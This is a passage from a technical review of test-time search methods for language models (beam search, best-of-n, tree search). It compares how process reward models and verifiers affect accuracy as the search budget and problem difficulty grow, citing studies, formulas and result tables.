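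These comparisons give search an advantage because it generated more text for each solution it returned. At each step, the policy wrote eight candidates for every partial solution the verifier kept, so a search that returned four solutions generated about as much text as 32 independent samples. If both methods had generated the same amount of text, repeated sampling would have caught up sooner.

Search loses coverage because its solutions tend to share early steps. If a policy solves a problem in 30% of attempts, 32 independent attempts will almost never all fail. But if the verifier keeps only partial solutions that contain the same mistake, all 32 final solutions can fail.

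Coverage still rose as the search returned more solutions. In a second experiment, Yu, Li and Wang kept the number of retained partial solutions fixed at eight but had the verifier choose them from more candidates. On MATH, coverage did not improve, and in some cases it fell. When a search retains only eight partial solutions, one that the verifier overrates can displace a sound one.

### Where the searches failed

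To find out why searches failed, Yu, Li and Wang examined runs in which the value model chose eight partial solutions from 64 candidates. They had the policy finish each candidate 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and called the candidate valid if any attempt reached the correct answer. They attributed a failure to generation if the policy wrote no valid candidate at some step, and to selection if it wrote valid candidates but the value model kept none.

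Selection accounted for 77% to 89% of the failed searches, depending on the policy and benchmark. These figures apply only to the value model, since the analysis did not cover the PRM.

The definition of a valid candidate is generous. If a policy solves a problem in 10% of attempts, a first step that neither helps nor hurts would count as valid 81% of the time with 16 continuations. Many valid candidates may therefore have been no better than starting over, yet the verifier still often failed to keep any of them.

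At the first step, more problems had at least one valid candidate as the number of candidates grew to 256. But the verifier's success at keeping a valid one improved only slightly, leveled off or declined, so the gap between how often a valid candidate existed and how often the verifier kept one widened. Keeping more candidates, up to 16, narrowed this gap but did not close it.

The verifiers also did worse on unfamiliar problems. At 32 solutions, search with the value model trailed repeated sampling on one difficulty level of MATH by 19.3 points when Yu, Li and Wang included that level in training, and by 25.8 points when they left it out.

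### A formula for the largest useful pool

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on how many candidates a search should choose from at each step. In their model, one of the n candidates is correct, and its true quality is higher than that of the others by Δ. Each candidate's score is its true quality plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

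The correct candidate gets only one draw of noise, while the best of the wrong ones benefits from the luckiest of n − 1 draws. This raises its expected score by approximately σ√(2 log(n − 1)). The advantage of the correct candidate disappears when this amount equals Δ, which happens at

n = 1 + e^(Δ²/(2σ²)).

Dalal and colleagues call this the largest useful pool. In their experiments, a search of width k keeps k partial solutions and generates k continuations of each, so the pool has k² candidates. If the largest useful pool has n candidates, the largest useful width is the square root of n, rounded down.

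| Δ/σ | 1 | 2 | 2.33 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest useful pool | 2.6 | 8.4 | 16 | 91 |
| Largest useful width | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |

The limit is very sensitive to score quality. Raising Δ/σ from 2 to 3 allows a pool about eleven times as large.

This result seems to contradict the previous section, where Gaussian noise of constant size never made best-of-n worse. The results differ because this one assumes exactly one correct candidate, however large the pool. If candidates are independent samples, a larger pool also contains more correct ones, and the highest-scoring of these also benefits from noise that raises its score.

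The following table shows how often the highest-scoring candidate is correct when Δ/σ = 2. In the second row, each candidate independently has a one-in-eight chance of being correct.

| Pool size | 8 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one correct candidate | 71% | 32% | 12% |
| Each correct with probability 1/8 | 52% | 95% | 99% |

The values in the first row fall because every added candidate is wrong. The scores are still useful there, since the highest-scoring of 100 candidates is correct 32% of the time, compared with 1% for a random pick. The model has no term for how often an ordinary single sample is correct, so we cannot use it to find when search becomes worse than not searching. It best describes a search in which one partial solution is sound and all the additional candidates come from unsound ones.

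Dalal and colleagues describe their limit as cautious because there may be more than one correct candidate, and because a beam search of width k loses the correct one only if at least k wrong candidates score higher. In their model, search is therefore safe up to the limit and may still help beyond it, so the formula poorly predicts the actual turnover point.

### How far do the experiments test the formula?

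Dalal and colleagues tested three policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. They guided the search with either Math-Shepherd, a PRM for mathematics, or the policy's own perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the policy.

| Policy | Score | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
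| Qwen2.5-7B | PRM | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRM | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | PRM | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% |

With the PRM, all three policies did best at width 4, the largest width tested. Wider searches would have required too much compute, since one subject at width 4 took about a week on a single GPU. The experiment therefore did not reach a turnover point for PRM-guided search.

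With perplexity as the score, accuracy stayed flat for one policy and fell for the other two. The standard errors for those two policies at width 4 are 3.4 and 2.7 points, so neither fall is certain by itself. The results agree with the general idea that search needs good scores, but they do not test the exponential formula, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ/σ for either kind of score.

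The researchers also looked at biology questions on which a single sample was right and a width-4 search guided by perplexity was wrong. In one case, the search selected a wrong path over a correct one by a margin of only 0.009. In 44% of 2,770 selections, the two best scores were within 0.1 of each other. They suggest treating such narrow margins as a warning that the scores cannot reliably guide a wider search. The warning is only a rough one, though, because the two leading candidates may both be correct.

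### Newer reward models and larger searches

In *From Correctness to Utility*, Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026) report the clearest recent fall in beam search results. They compared four kinds of verifier at search sizes from N = 4 to N = 100. One was an ordinary PRM, which they trained on automatic labels from the Math-Shepherd project to judge whether each step was correct. The table shows this PRM's results.

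| Policy | Benchmark | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 43.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gaokao | 39.0% | 37.9% | 41.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | 66.4% | 68.4% | 72.8% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Gaokao | 58.7% | 60.3% | 61.6% | 42.3% |

Accuracy peaked at N = 8 or N = 20 in all four cases. Three of the declines were between 14 and 21 points, far more than chance would produce. In the *AgentV-RL* experiments, best-of-n with a Math-Shepherd verifier lost only 3.8 points on Gaokao problems between n = 32 and n = 128. The comparison is loose because the policies and verifiers were different, but it suggests that this kind of PRM reduces accuracy more in beam search than in best-of-n.

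Accuracy never fell as N grew when Zhou and colleagues used their own verifier, which predicts how much a partial solution improves the chance of solving the problem over starting from scratch. They estimated this improvement by having six small language models attempt each problem with and without the partial solution. At N = 100, accuracy on MATH-500 reached 73.6% for Llama and 78.0% for Qwen.

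The type of label doesn't fully explain the difference. A conditional reward model in the same comparison was also trained on Math-Shepherd labels, but its training linked the step scores to the final outcome. Its accuracy also rose from N = 4 to N = 100 with both policies. The training method may therefore matter as much as the labels.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, from September 2026, covers a narrower range of search sizes but allows a comparison of beam search with best-of-n. The search kept four partial solutions, and the policy wrote 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each, so the PRM chose from 16, 32 or 48 candidates. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, which solves 65.8% of MATH-500 with a single sample. The best-of-n figures are again averages over n from 8 to 128.

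| Reward model | Best-of-n | Beam, 16 candidates | Beam, 32 | Beam, 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on human step labels | 76.0% | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.4% |
| Outcome-supervised value model | 77.9% | 73.1% | 75.2% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 79.9% | 74.8% | 74.0% | 75.8% |
| The paper's new PRM | 78.3% | 76.0% | 78.6% | 79.8% |

Beam search did worse than a single sample when it used the PRM trained on human step labels, although best-of-n with the same kind of PRM gained about ten points. Only the new PRM made beam search better than the best-of-n average. The two experiments may have used different sampling settings, which could explain part of the gap, but results vary much more between reward models with beam search than with best-of-n.

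The paper's tests of its own design gave a similar result, with all six changes hurting beam search more than best-of-n. Training the new PRM without any outcome labels, for example, lowered accuracy by 2.4 points with best-of-n and by 12.5 points with beam search. These averages come from different policies and benchmarks, so the exact ratio means little. Beam search probably suffers more because it needs good scores at every step, while best-of-n mainly needs a good score for the finished answer.

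Most of the reward models in this paper showed no clear decline within the range tested. Accuracy was lower with 12 continuations than with 4 in only five of the 26 combinations of reward model and benchmark, and the largest drop was 3.4 points. However, this increase, from 16 to 48 candidates, is much smaller than the one Zhou and colleagues tested, and their largest drops appeared only after N = 20.

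### A result from summarization

Too much search can also worsen results outside mathematics. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) used beam search to summarize Reddit posts. They trained the policy on preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), without a separate reward model. They show mathematically that searching for likely text under such a policy is equivalent to searching for text with a high learned reward.

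GPT-4 compared a 2.8-billion-parameter policy's summaries of 256 posts with the summaries people had preferred. Keeping five candidate texts during the search raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over ordinary generation. With more than five, the win rate fell and the summaries became extremely long. GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher, so quality may have fallen more than the win rate did.

Five is small compared with the best n in most chat studies, which was around 16 in *AlpacaFarm* and far higher in some of Gao and colleagues' experiments. But this search selects after every token instead of every sentence or step, so a summary of ordinary length involves dozens of selections. Rafailov and colleagues did not run best-of-n with the same implicit reward, so their results don't allow a direct comparison.

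### Does Monte Carlo tree search have the same problem?

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), best known from programs that play Go, builds a tree of partial solutions. It repeatedly chooses a branch to extend, favoring branches that look promising but also trying ones it has rarely visited. After each attempt, it updates its estimates for every step along that branch.

Snell and colleagues did not test MCTS, but they argue that their lookahead search is largely representative of it. In their view, the random exploration in MCTS is mainly useful for learning how good each position is. A trained PRM already provides those estimates, so exploration is less useful, and MCTS without exploration is essentially lookahead search. If they are right, MCTS should perform poorly too, as lookahead search did.

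However, exploration can also help when the estimates are wrong, because it lets MCTS return to a branch that it passed over earlier. Beam and lookahead search discard such branches permanently, so lookahead search may be a poor substitute for MCTS when the PRM is unreliable. Returning to old branches takes more computation, so MCTS might not be the better choice at a given budget even if it turned over later.

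Yu, Li and Wang tested one part of MCTS by itself. They had the policy finish each partial solution once, then scored the finished solution instead of the partial one. With this change, the value model kept a valid candidate 1.8 percentage points more often on GSM8K and 1.7 points more often on MATH. Averaging the two scores worked less well and slightly lowered the result on MATH. Finished solutions seem easier to judge, but the gains are small given that the policy must finish every candidate at every step.

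### When exact scores are not enough

More accurate scores make search safer, but beam search can fail even when the verifier's scores are exact. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) points out that even then, methods designed to find the highest reward can sometimes do worse at finding it than methods designed to sample.

Suppose, for example, that a policy begins half of its essays with a safe outline, which always leads to a quality of 0.6, and half with a bold outline, which leads to a quality of 1 or 0 with equal probability, depending on the last step. A beam search that ranks beginnings by their exact expected quality gives the safe outline 0.6 and the bold one 0.5. If it keeps the best quarter of 16 beginnings, it will almost always keep only safe ones and end at 0.6. A larger search does not help, because the number of safe beginnings grows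 along with the number the search keeps.

Best-of-n avoids this problem. A quarter of finished essays have a quality of 1, so with exact scores it returns one of them 68% of the time at n = 4 and 99% of the time at n = 16. Beam search fails because the average over possible continuations does not show how good the best continuation is.

### Search methods for noisy scores

One simple remedy is to choose candidates partly at random. Instead of always keeping the eight highest-scoring candidates, Yu, Li and Wang drew eight at random, giving higher-scoring ones better odds. This kept a valid candidate more often in every setting they tried. On MATH, the gain was 2.8 percentage points when the draw depended strongly on the scores and 6.1 points when it depended on them least.

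The second figure shows that an almost random choice did better than the value model's ranking. The model's scores are estimated probabilities, and in the loosest setting a candidate with a score of 1 was only about 11% more likely to be drawn than one with a score of 0. The ranking may have done worse partly because the highest-scoring candidates often resemble each other, so a mistake in one is likely to be in all of them. The test covered single selections, not complete searches, so it does not show that a nearly random search would solve more problems.

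Rohatgi and colleagues propose backtracking, which lets a search undo its earlier steps. To show how small errors can build up, they first consider a policy that writes strings of the letters a, b and c, where the goal is to produce random strings without any c. If the verifier overrates every string ending in a by 10%, a method that picks each letter according to these scores will pick a about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The bias is barely noticeable in a short string, but after 10,000 letters it gives about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, while chance alone would rarely cause a difference of more than 100. None of the strings contains a c, so the error distorts the mix of outputs without lowering their accuracy.

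The VGB algorithm moves randomly through the tree of partial solutions, either adding a step or erasing the last one at each move. The weight for erasing is the value of the current partial solution, and the total weight for adding a step is the average value of the possible next steps. If the verifier gives the current solution 0.8 but the next steps only 0.2 on average, the algorithm erases with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. If the current solution gets 0.2 and the next steps average 0.8, it erases only 20% of the time. The algorithm therefore tends to back out of an overrated partial solution, because the steps that follow it get lower scores.

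Rohatgi and colleagues prove that small errors no longer build up with length if every intermediate value is within a constant factor of the truth and the final answer can be checked exactly. Under these conditions, the algorithm can come as close as desired to the intended mix of outputs. The number of moves it needs grows roughly with the cube of a solution's length, or with the square in a slightly modified version.

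The researchers tested VGB on completing strings of balanced brackets and writing test cases for simple Python functions. On the bracket task, no step-by-step selection method they tested was both more accurate and more varied than VGB. VGB usually needed more computation, and the researchers did not test whether it prevents accuracy from falling as a PRM-guided search in mathematics grows.

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different source of noise, which is error in the estimated token probabilities. Its beam search keeps the partial answers that the policy considers most likely and uses a reward model only to choose among the finished ones. It estimates the probability of each next token by sampling N of them and counting. If a token with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 appears once in 100 samples, its estimated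 probability is 1%, or 100 times too high. With a large vocabulary, many such tokens can appear and crowd out the correct one.

He and colleagues construct a case in which the correct token has probability 1/C at every step. Ordinary beam search then loses the correct answer at least half the time unless N, the number of samples at each step, exceeds C²/16. If the correct token has a probability of 2%, C is 50 and the threshold is about 156 samples. To address this, they discard tokens that appear too rarely before choosing which partial answers to keep. For answers of a fixed length, the required number of samples then grows only slightly faster than C. In simulations, the filter helped most on hard problems, where one attempt in 100 succeeded, and ordinary beam search did nearly as well on easier ones.

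The ideal cutoff depends on the probability of the correct token, which is unknown in practice, so a practical version keeps tokens that appear at least 30% as often as the most common one. The proof also assumes that the policy gives the correct answer a higher probability than any wrong answer, and that the same is true of every prefix of the answer. When the policy's most likely answer is wrong, the search can discard the correct one no matter how many samples it draws.

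## Does the fall come sooner on easy or on hard problems?

One study found that beam search can lose accuracy on easy problems while it still helps on harder ones. Another found that beam search falls furthest behind repeated sampling on hard problems. The two studies measured different things, and a single search could produce both results.

### Where beam search loses accuracy

Snell and colleagues defined difficulty by how often their policy solved a problem. They drew 2,048 samples for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, calculated the share that were correct, and sorted the problems into five equal bins. MATH also has difficulty levels assigned by people, but the policy's success rate better predicted how much extra computation would help.

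At budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 candidates, beam search lost accuracy in the two easiest bins as the budget grew, while weighted best-of-n did not. In bins 3 and 4, beam search consistently did better than best-of-n. In bin 5, the hardest, neither method made much progress.

Snell and colleagues suggest that the PRM scores easy problems mostly correctly, so a stronger search mainly amplifies any irrelevant features that the PRM has learned to reward. On harder problems, the policy rarely finds a correct answer by itself, and step-by-step guidance makes one more likely.

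This beam search always keeps a quarter of its candidates, which lets a rare mistake spread. Suppose 1% of first steps are wrong but score very highly, as do all their continuations. The search draws at least one such step 4% of the time with a budget of 4, and 92% of the time with a budget of 256. One bad step then grows to 4 partial solutions in the second round, 16 in the third and 64 in the fourth, which fills the beam at the larger budget. On an easy problem, these would replace solutions that were mostly right. Independent samples cannot displace each other, and in weighted best-of-n a few overrated solutions would have to outweigh a large correct majority.

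Plain best-of-n lacks this protection, and it did lose a little accuracy on easy problems with Lightman and colleagues' outcome reward model.

### Where search falls furthest behind

Yu, Li and Wang used MATH's human-assigned difficulty levels, from 1 (easiest) to 5. The table shows beam search's coverage minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, with DeepSeekMath 7B as the policy. They guided the search with the value model trained on final answers or with a PRM.

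| Test problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, absent from training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
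| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With one solution, search had higher coverage at every difficulty level, with the largest advantage on levels 2 to 4, but with 32 solutions its coverage was lower at every level. The gap at 32 solutions grew steadily with difficulty when the value model guided the search. When the PRM guided it, the gap grew up to level 4 and then narrowed somewhat.

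Yu, Li and Wang also looked at the steps where the value model discarded every partial solution that could still lead to a correct answer. This happened most often when few of the candidates were usable. Hard problems have more steps with few usable candidates, so the search is least reliable on these problems, even though it is supposed to help most with them.

### How the two studies differ

| | Snell and colleagues | Yu, Li and Wang |
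|---|---|---|
| Measure | Accuracy of the selected answer | Coverage |
| Baseline | Weighted best-of-n | Repeated sampling without selection |
| Difficulty | The policy's success rate | Human-assigned levels |
| Verifier | PRM trained on the same policy's continuations | Value model trained on the policy's own solutions, or PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data |
| Policy | PaLM 2-S* | DeepSeekMath 7B |
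| Candidates per step at the largest budget | 256 | 256 |

Whether search or best-of-n looks better on hard problems depends most on the choice of measure. Suppose 32 independent samples include a correct solution on 60% of hard problems, but best-of-n selects one on only 20%. A search might return a correct solution on 35% of the problems and select one on 30%. The search would then trail best-of-n by 25 points in coverage but lead by 10 points in accuracy. This is plausible because the solutions a search returns tend to resemble each other, so when one is correct, many of the others often are too.

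The baselines also contribute to the difference. Best-of-n uses the same PRM as beam search, so the PRM's errors can hurt both. Repeated sampling is measured by coverage, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 32 solutions is correct, even if no reward model could identify the correct one.

Ranking problems by human-assigned level also gives a different order from ranking them by success rate. A level 5 problem may be easy for a particular policy, which could make a trend harder to see but probably would not reverse it.

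The PRMs also differ. Yu, Li and Wang describe the Math-Shepherd data as noisy and suggest that this may explain why their PRM did worse than the value model. But the value model was trained on the policy's own solutions, and its gap also grew with difficulty, so noisy PRM data cannot fully explain the pattern.

Both studies found that search helps most on moderately difficult problems, at least when it returns few solutions. Search can also be more accurate than best-of-n on hard problems even though it discards many correct solutions that repeated sampling would have kept.

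The studies conflict over whether a larger search keeps helping on hard problems. Beam search stayed ahead of best-of-n in Snell and colleagues' difficulty bins 3 and 4 up to a budget of 256. In Yu, Li and Wang's searches that always kept eight partial solutions, adding candidates did not improve coverage, even on the unfamiliar level 5 problems. The results might differ because Snell and colleagues kept a fixed quarter of the candidates, and so kept more as the budget grew. Measuring both coverage and selected accuracy for the same search, with problems grouped by the policy's success rate, would help settle the question.

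### One verifier, an easy problem and a hard problem

The same verifier can make accuracy fall sooner on an easy problem and pass over more correct solutions on a hard one. Suppose the policy solves the easy problem 80% of the time and the hard one 5% of the time. On both problems, 5% of wrong solutions score above every correct one, and the rest score below every correct one.

Plain best-of-n succeeds if the samples contain no overrated solution and at least one correct solution. If o is the share of all samples that are overrated and w is the share that are wrong but not overrated, its accuracy is

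(1 − o)^n − w^n.

The overrated share is 1% on the easy problem and 4.75% on the hard one, because the hard problem has more wrong solutions.

| n | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, accuracy | 80% | 96% | 85% | 53% |
| Easy problem, coverage | 80% | Over 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Hard problem, accuracy | 5% | 16% | 27% | 4% |
| Hard problem, coverage | 5% | 19% | 56% | 96% |

Accuracy peaks at n = 3 on the easy problem and n = 14 on the hard one. On the easy problem, three samples almost always include a correct solution, so further samples do little except add wrong solutions that the reward model scores too highly. On the hard problem, the first correct solution may appear only in later samples. But at n = 16, the gap between coverage and accuracy is larger on the hard problem, at 29 points compared with 15 on the easy one.

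Voting changes the result on the easy problem. Among 64 samples, on average about 51 are correct and fewer than one is overrated, so weighted best-of-n would almost certainly return the correct answer. On the hard problem, about 3 samples are correct, 3 are overrated and 58 are wrong in other ways. If the overrated samples share an answer, that answer could easily win the vote, and so could a wrong answer shared by many of the other 58.

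With bell-curve scores, too, the answer depends on what "sooner" means. In the earlier example, correct solutions score 2 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones score 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Whatever the policy's success rate, a solution is most likely to be correct at a score of 3.6 and becomes less likely to be correct as the score rises further. About 4.5% of samples score above 3.6 if the policy succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 1.8% if it succeeds 20% of the time. Best-of-n therefore reaches these scores, and accuracy starts to fall, at a smaller n on the easier problem.

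However, the best wrong score catches up with the best correct one sooner on the harder problem. Yano and colleagues give a formula for this crossover that ignores the success rate, so it gives about n = 3,000 for both problems. Their fuller equation accounts for how many solutions of each kind there are, and it puts the crossover at about n = 180,000 for the 80% problem and n = 110 for the 20% problem. These values are rough, but they show how much the success rate can matter when it is far from 50%.

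These examples assume that the verifier separates right answers from wrong ones equally well on both problems. If it does this less well on hard problems, accuracy could fall sooner on those.

### When few candidates are correct

A verifier with fixed error rates becomes less useful as problems get harder, even when its accuracy never falls. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, considers a verifier that only accepts or rejects solutions, with the final answer drawn at random from the accepted ones. If p is the policy's success rate, τ the share of correct solutions the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong ones it accepts, accuracy rises with n toward the limit

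τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

With τ = 90% and f = 10%, the limit is 97% on a problem that the policy solves 80% of the time, but only 32% on one that it solves 5% of the time. More samples never lower accuracy under this rule, because it does not favor the highest scores.

Real error rates also vary with difficulty. Iyengar found that on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, the rates at which language-model judges accepted right and wrong answers both correlated with question difficulty. A model that checks software patches was more lenient on easy issues. With 64 samples on GPQA, using nine judge calls instead of one improved results by 4.8 points, whereas a prediction that ignored the link with difficulty gave a gain of 10.0 points.

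In a step-by-step search, a shortage of good candidates can cause repeated errors. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyzes a search that keeps the highest-scoring partial solution at each step. A weak policy produces fewer partial solutions that can still succeed and more that could win because the reward model scores them far too high.

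For example, suppose a search chooses from 16 partial solutions, and the good ones are better than the bad ones by twice the standard deviation of the PRM's errors. The search picks a bad one about 0.3% of the time if 12 are good, and about 41% of the time if only one is. After ten such choices, about 97% of searches would still be on a workable path in the first case and fewer than 1% in the second.

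Keeping several partial solutions helps because the search then fails only if enough bad candidates outrank all the good ones. Joo and Klabjan prove lower bounds on the probability of failure, which show that a wider beam reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### Tests with newer models

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, tested policies with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and several PRMs. They replaced the five equal bins with fixed limits on how often the policy solves a problem, because equal bins had become uninformative for strong policies. Problems are easy if the policy solves them at least half the time, medium if 10% to 50% of the time, and hard if less than 10%. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solved 76.2% of MATH-500 problems more than 80% of the time, so problems that are easy for it would fill the three easiest of the five equal bins and most of the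 fourth.

| Policy size | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7 billion | Best-of-n | Beam search | Beam search |
| 7 to 32 billion | Diverse tree search | Diverse tree search | Beam search |
| 72 billion | Best-of-n | Best-of-n | Best-of-n |

Diverse tree search divides the budget among several independent beam searches, so it cannot spend the whole budget on one overrated beginning. The results for small and medium-sized policies agree with Snell and colleagues' finding that beam search is more useful on harder problems. But these results only show which method did best, so they do not establish whether any method's accuracy fell, and the pattern did not hold for the 72-billion-parameter policy.

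The choice of PRM also strongly affected the results. Liu and colleagues found that search with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved considerably with larger budgets when they used the Skywork or Qwen2.5-Math PRMs, but did worse than majority voting when they used Math-Shepherd or another family of PRMs. Yu, Li and Wang trained their PRM on Math-Shepherd data, so the large PRM gaps they found may not apply to better PRMs.

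When Liu and colleagues increased the budget for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to 512, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.2% on MATH-500 but fell from 16.7% to 10.0% on AIME24, a harder set of 30 competition problems. The fall amounts to two problems, so it could easily be chance.

Wide searches that use no reward model can also fail on hard problems. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight open models on AIME and GPQA with a beam search that keeps the most probable text. Accuracy stayed flat or fell as the beam widened, and for some reasoning models it dropped sharply once the beam held more than two candidates. Reward-model errors cannot explain these results, so a fall in accuracy on a hard benchmark is not by itself evidence of overoptimization.

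### Problems unlike the training data

Unfamiliar problems are often also difficult, so the two effects are hard to separate. Yu, Li and Wang's experiment separates them fairly well, because it uses the same test problems with and without similar ones in training. Removing level 5 problems from training widened the value model's gap at 32 solutions from 23.9 to 32.8 points. The PRM's gap widened only from 37.8 to 39.1 points, perhaps because the PRM was already doing so badly. The policy was also trained without these problems, but this affected the baseline too, because both methods used the same policy.

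Relying less on the verifier helped more on unfamiliar problems. Choosing candidates partly at random, as described in the previous section, kept a usable partial solution more often, by 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points on GSM8K and by 5.3 to 11.8 points on the levels absent from training.

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) found a similar weakness in a newer PRM. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its matching PRM on 23 mathematics benchmarks. The PRM's scores correlated better with correctness on GSM8K and MATH, which were in its training data, than on the other benchmarks. The correlation was also weaker early in a solution, at about 0.37 ten steps before the end compared with about 0.5 near the end. A search that relies on early scores is therefore especially likely to go wrong on unfamiliar problems that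 need many steps.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, since some of the other benchmarks are also harder. Cinquin and colleagues did not increase the search budget far enough to look for a point where more search starts to worsen results.

### Choosing a method by difficulty

Snell and colleagues used their results to choose a search method for each problem, a strategy they call compute-optimal scaling. For each difficulty bin and compute budget, they found the method that did best on half of the problems and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. With 16 generations per problem, this strategy nearly matched the accuracy of best-of-n with 64.

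In practice, users don't know the correct answers, so they cannot calculate the policy's success rate. Snell and colleagues therefore also estimated difficulty from the PRM's average score for the final answers. This worked about as well as using the success rate at small budgets, but some of the advantage disappeared at larger ones. A problem with many convincing wrong answers could get a high average score and be classed as easy, which might lead the rule to choose the wrong method.

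The fourfold saving excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty. Both versions used 2,048 samples per problem, 32 times as many as the best-of-64 baseline. Snell and colleagues note that a user could reuse these samples when answering the problem, but this would save little for someone who only planned to draw 16. Their result shows how much compute a good choice of method could save if estimating difficulty took little compute.

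They also applied the rule to a policy trained to revise its own answers. Results on easy problems were best when the whole budget went to successive revisions, while hard problems often needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the mix by difficulty outperformed best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example with 64 samples instead of 256. This comparison also leaves out the computation needed to estimate difficulty.

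Iyengar instead measures the policy and verifier on a small set of labeled problems, then chooses one plan for similar new problems. The method estimates how success rates and verifier errors vary across problems and predicts the accuracy of each possible plan. In tests on mathematics, science, programming and software-engineering tasks, its best version came within 0.02 to 0.65 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight. The labeled set typically needs 8 to 64 samples per problem, but users can reuse the measurements for many later problems.

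The best way to use a verifier can also change with the number of attempts. On a set of software issues, an agent solved 32.5% with one attempt, but only 25.1% when a verifier had to approve the result, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's method used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter threshold for four or more.

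## How common is the fall with current reward models?

Clear falls appear to be uncommon at small n, except in programming. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of reward model and task. In six, all on one programming benchmark, the highest-scoring answers were correct less often than the average answer. However, the test used only 32 answers per prompt and reward models from 2024 or earlier, and it didn't cover open-ended chat.

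### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

The answers came from a public dataset for comparing reward models, introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). It covers mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), short Python programs (MBPP+) and instructions that a program can check (IFEval). Four policies generated the answers: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Each task has about 510 prompts with 32 answers each, and a program marked every answer as correct or incorrect.

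Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a policy's answers were correct. Selection makes no difference when all answers are right or all are wrong, so gains and losses look larger on the remaining prompts than they would on the full benchmarks. Readers can also learn little from the results about very easy or very hard problems.

For each combination of 13 reward models and each task, Gui and colleagues compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers to a prompt with the accuracy of all 32. A combination has a bad top eighth if the top four are correct less often, on average, than all 32. Gui and colleagues also calculated best-of-n accuracy at every n up to 32 and checked for a statistically supported rise and then fall.

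A deliberately crude scorer based on verbosity served as a check that the method could detect failures. It had a bad top eighth on all five tasks. None of the 13 learned reward models had one on the four tasks outside programming.

### Six failures in programming

The table shows the six failures on MBPP+. Ranking accuracy is how often the reward model scored a correct program above an incorrect one. The last column shows how much performance fell from the best n to n = 32.

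| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Top eighth compared with average | Best n | Loss by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus, 7 billion | 53.7% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 51.4% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | 46.4% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 47.7% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2, 7 billion | 45.2% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |
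| Starling, 7 billion | 38.7% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus met the strict definition of a rise and fall, with a loss of between 1.8 and 10.0 points (95% confidence interval). Skywork's curve had the same shape, but the evidence for a fall was too weak. Starling, Nemotron and the larger InternLM2 model made results worse from the second sample on, so a user would have done better to pick a single program at random. The smaller InternLM2 model may have done the same, but its loss was no longer significant after correcting for the number of combinations tested.

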